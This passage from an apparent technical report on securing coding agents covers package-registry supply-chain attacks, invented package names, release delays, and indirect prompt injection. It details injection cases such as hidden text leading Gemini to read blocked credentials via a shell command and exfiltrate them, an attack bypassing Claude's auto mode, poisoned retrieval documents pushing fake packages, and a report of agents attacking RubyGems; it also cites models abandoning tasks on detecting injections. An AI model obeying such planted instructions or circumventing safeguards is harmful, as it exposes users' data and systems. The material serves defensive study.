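The snapshot may also help less than live search on the tasks it covers, for example because its search software misses the relevant passage. If it delivers only two-thirds of live search's benefit on those tasks, the remaining loss in the 15% case is 2.45 points instead of 1.05. Improving the search might then help more than adding pages.

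A small average loss can hide a serious problem for a few people. If the snapshot works perfectly, the remaining 1.05-point loss comes from the 3% of all tasks that it doesn't cover, and more than half of those tasks still fail. If they all belong to one team that uses a rare library, that team will find the agent unreliable even though the company's average looks fine.

Measuring the overall loss directly takes a large experiment. An operator needs roughly 1,000 independent runs with lookup and 1,000 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5.25-point fall from an 80% success rate at the usual 5% significance level. If the operator tests only tasks that need unfamiliar documentation, about 30 runs in each condition are enough to detect a fall from 80% to 45%. The operator can then sample past tasks to estimate how common such tasks are.

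The operator has to choose those tasks before comparing the results. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends checking that agents used the tool on each task, but warns that dropping tasks after seeing which condition won inflates the reported effect. The operator can use a trial run with lookup turned on to see which tasks lead the agent to open documentation, then finalize the list before running any of them offline.

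## How well do controlled repositories protect against malicious and invented packages?

An approved-only repository stops most attacks that depend on a misleading package name, because reviewers have not approved that name. It is weaker against a malicious new version of a package that reviewers already trust. The easiest defence against such a version is a release delay, which blocks each new version until it has been public for a set time. A pull-through proxy without further rules stops neither kind of attack.

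### Five ways in for a malicious package

During the Starlette upgrade, the agent adds new packages and updates existing ones, and attackers can exploit both. The table shows how well three controls protect against five attacks.

| Attack | Approved-only repository | Lockfile | Seven-day release delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike of a real name | Stops it | Doesn't cover newly added packages | Often stops it |
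| Invented name that an attacker registers | Stops it | Doesn't cover newly added packages | Often stops it |
| Company's private name claimed on a public registry | Stops it | Stops it for packages already listed | May not |
| Hijacked maintainer account | Depends on how soon reviewers approve new versions | Stops it until the next upgrade | Usually stops it |
| Long-prepared backdoor | Rarely stops it | Stops it until the next upgrade | Rarely stops it |

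**Lookalike names.** Attackers publish malicious packages whose names differ by a letter or two from those of popular packages, then wait for someone to mistype. An agent can also copy a misspelled name from a web page or a project's instructions. In March 2024, attackers uploaded so many lookalikes that PyPI temporarily suspended new uploads, according to *CHASE* (2026), a paper on analysing malicious packages. An approved-only repository returns an error for the misspelled name.

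**Private names.** Suppose the company has an internal package called `acme-billing`. An attacker who learns the name publishes version 99.0 of a different `acme-billing` on PyPI. If pip searches both sources, it normally installs the attacker's package because its version number is higher. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) traces the public disclosure of this attack to 2021. A pull-through proxy that merges internal and public packages can also select the attacker's package, so the operator must configure it never to look up internal names on the public registry. On npm, a company can also publish its packages under a prefix it owns, where outsiders can't register names. A release delay helps less here, because hardly anyone outside the company has a reason to install the fake package and report it.

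**Hijacked accounts.** An attacker who steals a maintainer's publishing token can release a malicious version of a package under its correct name. An approved list that admits packages by name, without fixing the version, will allow it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a related attack that researchers at SafeDep demonstrated. The attacker publishes a harmless script for agents that requests a package without specifying a version. At review time, that package is also harmless or doesn't exist yet. The attacker later publishes a malicious version, and the unchanged script installs it on its next run. Fixing the version would prevent this.

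**Long-prepared backdoors.** In 2024, after a long campaign to win the maintainer's trust, an attacker put a backdoor into XZ Utils, a compression tool that most Linux systems include. Reviewers would have seen an ordinary release from a trusted project. The release was public for about five weeks before an engineer noticed the backdoor, so waiting seven days before admitting new releases would not have kept it out. Against attacks like this, the operator relies mostly on limiting what installed code can access.

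How well two other controls work depends on what the malicious code does, however the package got in. Turning off install scripts blocks malicious code that runs during installation, which is still the most common kind. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) presents a scanner that found 219 new malicious packages on PyPI, 94.4% of which attacked during installation. Attackers would probably switch to code that runs later if more people turned off install scripts.

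That scanner took 34 seconds per package on average, so an operator could scan every package before admitting it. But Datadog Security Labs' *Dependency cooldowns* warns that scanners like Datadog's own detect malware only when they have rules for the signs a particular attacker leaves. Scanners also raise false alarms, and in research that *CHASE* cites, registry operators named these as a major obstacle to automatic scanning.

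The PyPI scanner study also found over 4,500 malicious packages in large mirrors of PyPI. An operator who copies a registry therefore has to track which packages the registry later removes, and delete them from the copy.

### How often models invent package names

When a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can register the name and wait for someone to install it. The most cited measurement of such recommendations is *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024). It tested 16 models, three from OpenAI and 13 open, on programming questions from Stack Overflow and on tasks that another model had written from the descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code.

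A Python module can have a different name from its package, so import statements don't reliably identify the packages that code needs. For example, `import yaml` requires PyYAML. The researchers therefore collected names from install commands in the answers and also asked each model which packages its code and the task required. They compared the names with lists of all packages on PyPI and npm in January 2024.

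Of the 2.23 million package names the models generated, 19.7% referred to packages that did not exist. There were 205,474 different names among these. On average, OpenAI's models invented 5.2% of their package names, and the open models invented 21.7%.

An attacker benefits most from invented names that a model repeats. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and reran each one ten times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. An attacker could therefore find many useful names by asking a model common questions a few times.

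Churilov gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, which produced 199,840 answers.

| Models | Share of package mentions that were invented |
|---|---|
| 13 open models from Spracklen and colleagues | 21.7% |
| Three OpenAI models from Spracklen and colleagues | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% |
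| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% |

The best open model now invents package names about as rarely as the commercial ones, but the commercial models have barely improved. The comparison is rough, because Churilov took names only from install commands and import statements. Earlier versions of the study counted some correct module names as invented packages, and correcting this and other errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

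All five models invented the same 104 package names. Attackers can't register some of them, because PyPI prohibits certain names and a few of the npm names fall under a prefix that an organization owns. More than half are one letter away from a real package's name, so invented names and lookalike names overlap.

Attackers don't seem to have exploited invented names on a large scale. Churilov found that people registered 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months. One package carried malware, but Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 others. The models also suggested at least 23 other names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public during those six months. This had no detectable effect on registrations, but the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

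These figures allow a rough estimate of the risk. If a company's agents name 100,000 packages without checking them and 4% of the names are invented, someone would register the invented name within six months in about 44 of those 4,000 cases. Most of these packages may be harmless. The estimate assumes that people register frequently mentioned names no more often than rare ones, but attackers would presumably choose the names that models repeat most, which would raise the number.

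### Does checking the registry solve the problem?

None of these rates comes from an agent that can look up a package or try to install it. Churilov notes that retrieval could eliminate invented names in such agents, but did not test one. The closest evidence comes from *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). Averaged over the tested models, some of them very small, retrieving information for the model before it answered cut the invented share of Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5%. DoLa, a method that changes how the model chooses its next word, raised the share to 32.3%.

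Software around the model can also check package names. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a coding agent that extracts the names from each answer and tests whether they look invented. If one does, the agent tries again at a higher temperature, which makes the model's output more random, and eventually passes the task to another model. Raising the temperature should change the answer but may not improve it. The agent's last retry uses a temperature of 1.2, and Spracklen and colleagues found that models invented more names as the temperature rose, with a sharp increase in OpenAI's models above 1.

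If an agent uses pip to install a package whose name nobody has registered, pip reports an error, and the agent can look for the right package. But once an attacker registers the name, the same command installs malware, so checking that a package exists no longer protects the agent.

With an approved-only repository, the agent gets an error when it requests an unapproved package, whether or not that package exists on PyPI. But a reviewer could still approve a malicious package. For example, the agent might ask for an invented package that would supposedly convert old Starlette code, and a busy reviewer might find a package of that name on PyPI and admit it. Besides confirming that a package exists, the reviewer should check how old it is, who else uses it and whether it has a credible source repository. A release delay doesn't replace these checks, because an attacker can register a name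 months before any agent asks for it.

### What happened in recent registry attacks

The best-documented attacks of 2025 and 2026 involved real packages with many users. Registries removed them within hours, as the table shows.

| Package | Registry and date | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Nx | npm, August 2025 | Roughly 4–5 hours |
| LiteLLM | PyPI, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Telnyx | PyPI, March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes |

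According to *Dependency cooldowns*, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building JavaScript projects, at 22:32 UTC on 26 August. Someone alerted npm at 02:44, and npm removed the packages within an hour. By then the malware had stolen access keys and other secrets from thousands of developers. It also tried to explore victims' machines using AI command-line tools it found there.

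LiteLLM gives programs a single interface to many AI models, so coding agents and other AI software often install it as a dependency. The attackers got its publishing token through an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner the project used. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the first report came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI blocked the package 1 hour and 12 minutes later. An outside analysis had estimated the whole period at only 46 minutes.

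In those two and a half hours, people and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions over 119,000 times. PyPI compared this with LiteLLM's usual traffic and estimated that 40% to 50% of all installations took the newest version because they hadn't pinned a specific one. A lockfile made before the attack would have protected them.

Turning off install scripts would not have stopped the LiteLLM malware. As Willison explains in *22 posts tagged “supply-chain”*, one malicious version ran its code when a program imported part of LiteLLM. The other included a `.pth` file, which Python reads whenever it starts, so any later Python command could trigger the malware. A rule that accepts only prebuilt packages would have let both versions through.

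*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* reports that LiteLLM's code on GitHub stayed clean throughout, so reviewing it would not have helped either. Reviewers have to inspect the package file itself. Willison suggests that a missing GitHub release is a useful warning sign, since the malicious versions on PyPI had no matching one. A week later, attackers compromised Axios, a JavaScript package for web requests with 101 million weekly downloads, and those malicious versions also lacked a matching release. The attackers had tricked a maintainer in a campaign aimed at him personally.

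PyPI describes a cycle in which malware steals publishing tokens from developers' machines and attackers use the tokens to compromise more packages. The Shai-Hulud worm of 2025 automated this cycle on npm. It compromised more than 1,000 packages in two waves and, as part of a larger campaign, exposed an estimated 25,000 GitHub repositories, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026).

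The malware in LiteLLM reached AI developers because their tools depended on the package, but AI also helped to stop it. Callum McMahon, who reported the malware to PyPI, used Claude to confirm that the published file was malicious and to find out whom to contact.

Agents may also have attacked a registry themselves. Willison relays a report by Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx that OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems, the public registry for the Ruby language, in May 2026. Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* reports that hundreds of malicious packages were published over two days and that the registry stopped accepting new users. A repository that admits only approved packages would keep out new packages like these.

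### How a release delay works

An installer with a seven-day delay ignores every version less than seven days old and picks the newest of the rest. The operator relies on someone finding a malicious version within that week. The installer needs each version's release date, which PyPI and npm both publish.

Most major installers for Python and JavaScript added this delay feature between September 2025 and spring 2026, as Nesbitt (2026) shows in *Package managers need to cool down*. Dependabot, GitHub's bot for proposing dependency updates, now waits three days by default. People who set their own delay often choose seven days. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) looked at popular projects that had adopted Dependabot's delay and found that 64.3% of configurations with a general delay used seven days.

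Where the operator sets the delay matters for agents, because a setting in the project's files covers only installations that use those files. The essay *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* points out that one `pip install litellm` outside the project would have been enough to infect a machine. An agent can also switch the delay off by giving pip a different value on the command line.

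Applying the delay in the controlled repository is safer because the agent can't change the rule from inside the sandbox, provided that the sandbox blocks direct connections to the public registry. The community server gem.coop applies such a delay to Ruby packages. Users only have to point their installer at a special address to get a copy of the registry that holds back new releases for 48 hours.

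A partial rollout leaves some devices exposed. After the attack on the Axios package, OpenAI began setting its staff's package managers to delay installing new releases. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* reports that the TanStack attack in 2026 hit two employees' devices while this rollout was under way.

The delay also depends on an accurate release date. Nesbitt notes that Dependabot dates GitHub Actions, reusable build steps that projects share on GitHub, by when someone committed the code. Code committed 100 days ago but released yesterday passes a seven-day delay immediately. PyPI closed a different gap in July 2026, when it stopped accepting new files for releases older than 14 days. Before then, an attacker with a stolen token could have added a malicious file to a version that users had trusted for years.

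### Ten attacks and a seven-day delay

Nesbitt reports that the researcher William Woodruff examined ten attacks and found that eight had a window of opportunity of less than a week. Suppose ten malicious versions follow that pattern, staying available for 3, 4, 5, 12 and 30 hours, 2, 4 and 6 days, 5 weeks, and 3 years. The company's agents would install all ten if they could.

A delay of length d completely blocks a malicious version that the registry removes after a time w, as long as w is no longer than d. Otherwise, agents can install it for a period of w − d. If the company's agents install the newest permitted version at regular intervals of length t, the chance that they install the malicious one is:

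chance of infection = (w − d) / t, up to a maximum of 1

The table adds up these chances for a company whose agents install each package once a day.

| Release delay | Attacks blocked completely | Expected infections out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7 |
| 1 day | 4 | 5.25 |
| 3 days | 6 | 4 |
| 7 days | 8 | 2 |
| 40 days | 9 | 1 |

Without a delay, this company expects seven infections from the ten attacks, because its daily installation will probably miss the shortest ones. The seven-day delay prevents five of those infections. If its agents instead start new sandboxes every few minutes and install the newest versions each time, they will hit all ten attacks, and the same delay will prevent eight infections. A delay therefore helps companies that run many agents more than it helps a developer who upgrades once a month.

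Extending the delay from seven days to 40 stops only one more attack and makes every ordinary update wait an extra month. No practical delay would stop the last attack. *CHASE* cites one such case, a package that stole Amazon cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads.

Woodruff's ten attacks are probably not typical of all malicious packages, since people notice attacks on popular packages soonest and write about them most. Registry statistics have a similar bias. PyPI (2025) handled 66% of malware reports within 4 hours and 92% within 24, but it counted from when someone filed each report. The package that stole Amazon credentials could therefore count as a fast removal, even though nobody reported it for years.

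### When the new version is a security fix

A delay also holds back good releases. If Starlette's maintainers fix a serious flaw on Monday and attackers start exploiting it on Wednesday, a company with a seven-day delay is exposed until the following Monday. The agent's sandbox may be in little danger, but the service the agent is upgrading will run on the public internet.

The extra week can be harmful, even though it is short compared with the time such flaws go unnoticed. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found a median of about 71 months between a vulnerable version's release and the publication of its vulnerability. Before publication, few attackers know about the flaw, but afterwards anyone can read a description of it and compare the old code with the fix. The week after publication is therefore much riskier than an average week in those 71 months.

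Most tools allow exceptions to the delay for urgent fixes. Dependabot and Renovate, a similar bot, skip the delay for security updates by default. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the delay for a package if the version the project currently uses has a published security warning. An experimental feature of Cargo, Rust's package manager, lets a developer request one exact new version and records the choice in the lockfile, where colleagues can see it when they review the change.

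If an agent can make its own exceptions to the delay, an attacker might plant a message about an urgent security update to persuade it to install a malicious version. An operator can avoid this by having a person or a trusted program admit the fix to the controlled repository. The exception should cover only the exact version named in the security warning and any new dependencies it requires, because an attacker might publish a still newer version while people are rushing to upgrade.

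This route needs someone to watch for security warnings every day. A company that can't do that might prefer a shorter delay. In the worked example, a three-day delay still blocks six of the ten attacks, and a missed fix waits less than half as long.

### Does the delay only work if other people get attacked first?

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that people who delay installing new releases rely on everyone else to test them. Those who haven't set a delay get hacked and raise the alarm, and the registry removes the package before the others install it. If everyone waited seven days, the argument goes, nobody would be left to discover the attack.

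The LiteLLM case supports this. Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* explains that a bug made the malware start copies of itself until the machine crashed, which is how people found it. If nobody had installed LiteLLM that week, nobody would have seen a crash, and better-written malware might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

But security researchers also scan new PyPI packages and send reports through a special channel. In the Telnyx attack, reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic block. Maintainers may also notice a release that they didn't make, even if no one has installed it. A delay gives researchers and maintainers more time, so it would still have some value if everyone used one.

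The value of a delay depends on how many attacks scanners and maintainers would catch without any victims, and no study cited here measures that. Attackers could also write malware that does nothing suspicious for its first eight days. Scanners that read the code might still find it, but nobody would be alerted by a machine crashing during the delay.

The essay's alternative is an upload queue, in which the registry holds every new release for a few days before anyone can download it. Scanners and volunteers would examine the release during that time, and the registry would notify the maintainers that it was waiting. This would also protect people who have never heard of release delays. Debian already does something similar, since packages usually wait 2 to 10 days before moving from its "unstable" collection to "testing". PyPI and npm make new releases available almost immediately.

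An operator can build a small version of this queue into a controlled repository. The repository fetches each new release of an approved package as soon as it appears, then scans it and compares it with the source code on GitHub during the seven days before agents can install it. If the operator reports anything suspicious to the registry, the company helps find attacks instead of relying entirely on others to find them.

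## How well do offline sources protect against hidden instructions and data theft?

Offline sources protect well against data theft, because a sandbox without outbound access blocks uploads regardless of what the agent has read. They protect less well against hidden instructions. A controlled repository limits which code an agent can install, but the agent also reads the manuals, code comments and bug reports inside the sandbox. Outsiders wrote many of these, and an attacker can use such text to redirect the agent without any malware.

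### Instructions in a migration guide or an issue thread

Suppose the agent in the Starlette upgrade has open internet access and finds a migration guide that an attacker wrote. The attacker explains `lifespan` correctly but also claims, in type too small for a person to notice, that a migration service needs the project's settings. The harness adds the page to the same prompt as the user's request, and the model can't reliably tell whose instructions to follow. The agent may therefore read the database password from the settings file and send it to the attacker.

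PromptArmor, an AI security company, demonstrated a similar attack on Antigravity, Google's coding tool, in November 2025. Willison describes it in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. The attack used a web page disguised as a guide to connecting software to an Oracle product. Hidden text on the page led Google's model Gemini to collect Amazon credentials and pieces of code and send them out through a browser. Antigravity's file-reading tools blocked access to the credentials file, so Gemini read it with a shell command.

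Issue threads are easier to poison than manuals because anyone with a GitHub account can post in them. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub doesn't display but agents receive. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items, and 19 of them tried to steal secrets from the agent. In July 2026, for example, someone filed an ordinary-looking bug report with Google's Gemini CLI project that contained a hidden note instructing the project's issue-sorting agent to copy its GitHub access token to a place from which a later step might publish it.

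Maintainers write the README files that introduce their projects, but these files can contain attacks too. Nakibly and Babo found four attacks in the READMEs of two million popular repositories, a higher rate per item than in issues, pull requests and comments. An operator building a documentation snapshot therefore can't assume that text from maintainers is safe. Any stranger can plant an attack in an issue thread, though, while a README attack normally requires a maintainer willing to target the project's own users. The counts are lower bounds, because the search covered only hidden text and only a small sample of comments.

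### The three things a theft needs

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) argues that an attacker can use hidden instructions to steal data when an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted text that could contain those instructions, and can send data out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft, even if the model never recognizes an attack. Willison is sceptical of products that claim to detect 95% of injections, because attackers can keep rewording their instructions until one version gets through.

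Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, until models can reliably detect injections, an agent should have at most two of three properties in a session unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. The properties are processing untrusted input, having access to sensitive data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. The first two match Willison's, but his third covers only external communication.

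A coding agent can enable data theft even without outbound access. For example, a planted instruction could tell an agent in a sealed sandbox to weaken a service's password check. If the company then takes the changed code out of the sandbox and deploys it, attackers can steal data from the live service.

The table applies Willison's three conditions to the six levels of access.

| Level of access | Private data | Untrusted text | Way to send data out |
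|---|---|---|---|
| No network, fixed image | Remains | Project files and installed packages | Removed |
| Controlled repository only | Remains | Also text in any package the agent installs | Removed if the repository accepts no uploads and forwards no requests |
| Repository plus documentation snapshot | Remains | Also the stored manuals | As above |
| Cached web search | Remains | Also stored pages by almost anyone | Mostly removed, though the search provider receives the queries |
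| Allowlisted live sites | Remains | Also whatever people post on those sites | Remains if any site can receive data |
| Open internet | Remains | Anything public | Remains |

No level of restriction removes private data, so the operator has to do that separately, for example by giving the agent invented customer records for testing. Some untrusted text also remains at every level, so the strict levels rely mainly on preventing the agent from sending data out.

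Meta would let an agent have all three properties if a person approves its actions, but people are poor at catching dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. Only 13.6% refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for its automatic reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands, but the decline over a session is a problem for any company that relies on approval prompts.

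### How often do injections succeed?

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test, a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, they usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and conceal it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, so the researchers call the results an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

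Even a low rate offers little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, 200 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. In the competition, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so the participants weren't running out of ideas.

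*AutoRedClaw* (2026) tests two complete coding products, Codex and Claude Code, against standard injections and against attacks through the standing instructions in AGENTS.md or Claude Code's equivalent. When the attacker controlled AGENTS.md, more than 60% of attacks on Codex succeeded. A company that puts a documentation index in that file should therefore restrict who can edit it.

*Beyond the Payload* (2026) tests attacks planted in a project's configuration and test files. These attacks don't depend on web search, because the poisoned files come with the project. Their success rate varied widely with the software running the model. When the task was to run the tests, 51.3% of attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded in Codex but only 11.8% in OpenCode, another coding agent. Codex with GPT-5.5 raised an alert in only 2.5% of runs of that task. The success rate also depended on the user's wording.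 When the task was to prepare the environment, 12.5% of attacks on Codex with GPT-5.5 succeeded after a terse request and 32.5% after a vague one full of typing errors.

Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test newer models on 72 injection scenarios, ten times each. The table compares some of the results with those of the other product tests and with an experiment in which Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 attacks from GitHub.

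| Test | Agent or model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| *AutoRedClaw*, standard injections | Codex with GPT-5.4 | 23.3% |
| *AutoRedClaw*, standard injections | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.7% |
| *Beyond the Payload*, running tests | Codex with GPT-5.5 | 45.0% |
| *Beyond the Payload*, running tests | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.5% |
| Anthropic | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, full access | 19.03% |
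| Anthropic | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, automatic review | 5.83% |
| Anthropic | Claude Code with three Claude 5 models, auto mode | 0% |
| Nakibly and Babo | GPT-5.6 Luna | 19% |
| Nakibly and Babo | GPT-5.6 Terra and three Claude 5.5 models | 0% |

The tests used different attacks, so their success rates aren't comparable. No attack succeeded in auto mode's 720 runs, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, even if all the runs were independent. The ten runs of each scenario probably tend to end the same way. If we count each of the 72 scenarios as one independent test, the true rate could be as high as about 4%.

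Three weeks after Anthropic published its result, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reported a successful attack that tricks Claude into downloading an archive and running code from it. The security researcher Johann Rehberger claims the attack works 80% of the time. In a few cases, auto mode blocked Claude's attempts to stop the harmful code. A sandbox without outbound access would have prevented the download, whatever Claude or its reviewer decided.

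### What resistance costs

A model that refuses to continue when it detects an attack also leaves the user's task unfinished. In Nakibly and Babo's replay, Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer to 22 of the 43 poisoned items and Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 16. A few of these refusals persisted after the researchers removed the hidden text. An attacker could trigger such refusals just to stop a company's agent from working. Resisting an attack doesn't always require abandoning the task, since Sonnet often completed it and pointed out the injection in the same answer.

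*AutoRedClaw* shows a similar trade-off across products. Claude Code resisted more attacks than Codex but completed 36.7% of its tasks under attack, compared with 70.0% for Codex. The two agents used different models, so we can't attribute the whole gap to caution.

Removing hidden comments before the agent reads an item stopped every attack in the replay. But many projects use such comments to coordinate their own agents, and the filter removes those too. Nakibly and Babo recommend filtering by author, so that the agent receives hidden text from project members but not from strangers. A documentation snapshot rarely needs hidden comments, so the operator can delete them all.

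### Poisoned documentation

Packages in an approved repository can still contain hidden instructions, though operators sometimes treat their text as safe. A package's developers write its description, code comments and manual as well as its code, and OpenAI lists a dependency's README among the places where injections can appear. A reviewer looking for malware may skip a comment because it doesn't run, but an agent that opens the file will still read it.

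*ImportSnare* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) tested how well an attacker could influence generated code by poisoning the documents that a model retrieves. It used databases built from public collections of Python, Rust and JavaScript code. The simulated attacker could add altered copies of documents but couldn't change existing ones, and didn't know what users would ask. Each altered copy contained text that made the search software rank it higher and text that recommended a package whose name the attacker had chosen, such as `matplotlib_safe` instead of `matplotlib`.

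The researchers used 80% of a set of real programming questions to prepare the documents and the other 20% to test them. For each test question, the model received the ten highest-ranked documents. An attack succeeded if the model's code imported the attacker's package. The table shows the success rates for five of the packages.

| Attacker's package | Language | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
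|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `matplotlib_safe` | Python | 67.7% | 9.7% | 19.4% | 25.8% |
| `malware_seaborn` | Python | 53.3% | 46.7% | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| `requstss` | Python | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| `rsscraper` | Rust | 63.3% | 67.3% | 46.9% | 95.9% |
| `uuid_safe` | JavaScript | 10.3% | 1.3% | 3.8% | 5.1% |

Models mostly corrected misspelled package names such as `requstss`, but they often accepted reassuring ones such as `matplotlib_safe`. Two models even accepted `malware_seaborn` about half the time. The attack's success rate for `matplotlib_safe` began to rise when only about 3% of the documents on matplotlib were poisoned, which was 0.01% of the whole database.

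The attack worked less well with different search models. Against GPT-4o mini, the success rate for one fake package fell from 45.2% to 12.9% with one alternative and to zero with two others. An attacker who doesn't know how a company searches its documents would have a similar problem.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and only wrote code, so they could not look up the package. Newer agents may do better. The database was also more like a loose collection of code examples than a snapshot of official manuals, where an attacker would first have to get text past the maintainers.

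A repository limited to approved packages stops this attack, but it doesn't protect against a poisoned page that recommends using an approved package unsafely. For example, a page about Starlette could include instructions to turn off the check that a connection is encrypted. The agent could follow them without downloading anything new from the repository.

### Review, provenance records and frozen copies

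Operators can review documentation before they store it, but they need to read the raw files, because the text that attackers hide doesn't appear on the displayed page that people normally read. Searching for suspicious phrases helps little. Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub text for 3,721 phrases, and 116 of the 123 matches left after filtering were false alarms, often from people discussing prompt injection. When Ye and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to find their poisoned documents, it found only some.

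A provenance record gives a passage's author and the project version it came from. Meta applies this idea to a hypothetical internal coding agent that can reach production systems. Software filters everything the agent reads by author, and a person can admit material the filter wrongly excludes. For Starlette, the operator could admit pages from the maintainers' release and exclude forum posts.

However, provenance can't show that an author is honest. In one of the README attacks, the project's own lead developer wrote the instructions for visiting agents to buy a cryptocurrency token. Account age is a poor substitute for knowing the author, since the median attacker's account in Nakibly and Babo's study was 2.8 years old.

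A frozen copy prevents an attacker from changing a page after review. It also lets the operator give the agent exactly the text the reviewer saw, whereas a live site may show the agent something different. In an attack on Claude that Willison describes, the site showed its malicious instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude. But a frozen copy preserves any attack it contains. Of the 43 attacks on GitHub, 34 were still intact in November 2026, some of them in issues that maintainers had closed. A crawler collecting those threads would have stored the attacks too. An operator that later learns of an attack has to remove it from every copy.

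### Permitted sites can still carry data out

Because none of these checks catches everything, operators also need to limit what a misled agent can send. An allowlist does this only if none of the permitted sites will pass data to an attacker. In January 2026, PromptArmor showed that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could upload a user's files to an attacker's account through Anthropic's own service, which was on the allowlist. The default allowlist for Antigravity's browser included a site where people can set up an address and see the requests sent to it. Operators should therefore check whether strangers can receive data through a site before adding it, even if its owner is reputable.

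OpenAI offers the option to restrict agents to read-only methods, as does Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026). This blocks the most obvious uploads, but a request to read a page can still carry data. To guard against this, Anthropic had limited which addresses Claude's page-reading tool could open. The researcher Ayush Paul found an exception for links on pages that Claude had already opened, and used it to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since removed the exception.

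### Keeping credentials out of the sandbox

An agent often needs to use a password or access token but rarely needs to see it. Cloudflare's sandboxes can keep the real token in a proxy outside the sandbox, similar to the Claude Code setting that gives commands a placeholder. Cloudflare's proxy can also identify which sandbox sent a request, so an operator can assign each sandbox its own token.

The agent can still use the access that the token gives. If the token permits deleting repositories, a planted instruction can make the agent delete one even though the agent never sees the token. The operator should give the proxy a token with few permissions, or limit which requests the proxy adds it to. If an agent must hold credentials itself, Willison recommends accounts that are separate from the live service and have strict spending limits.

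Keeping credentials outside also does nothing for private data that the agent has to read, such as the company's source code.

### Closing the network after sensitive files are read

Some operators change an agent's network access during a session. Cloudflare suggests closing outbound access once a sandbox has downloaded its packages, much as Codex's two-phase design does. Meta describes a similar one-way switch. The agent first searches the internet without access to private systems, then loses its ability to communicate externally before it gains that access. Any malicious instructions it read earlier remain in its prompt and could still lead it to damage the company's code, but it can't send private data out.

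A more flexible rule takes effect only when the agent reads something sensitive. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* describes a sandbox from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, that supports this. It sends the agent's shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network requests through checkpoints that share one record of past actions. Suppose an operator uses it for the Starlette upgrade and blocks outbound requests after any file in a folder of customer data has been opened. An attack might then go as follows:

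1. The agent downloads Starlette 1.0, which the rule permits.
2. It reads a migration guide with a hidden instruction to send customer records to an outside address.
3. It follows the instruction and opens a customer file with a shell command. The sandbox permits this and records it.
4. It runs a Python script to send the file. The network checkpoint finds the earlier read in the record and blocks the request.

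The rule works even though the agent used one tool to read the file and another to send it. The rule can also interrupt legitimate work. If the agent opens a customer file to test the service and then finds that httpx is missing, it can't download the package. The operator could put test data in a different folder or have the agent install all packages first.

The rule takes effect only if the sandbox records the read. If the operator gives the agent direct access to a folder, the operating system still enforces the limits on that access, but reads from the folder don't appear in the shared record and so don't trigger the rule. AWS also acknowledges that the checkpoints add complex code, and a bug in it could let an agent bypass the policy. Strands Box is still a developer preview and runs only on Macs with Apple chips.

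## Why have AI laboratories taken training and testing off the live web?

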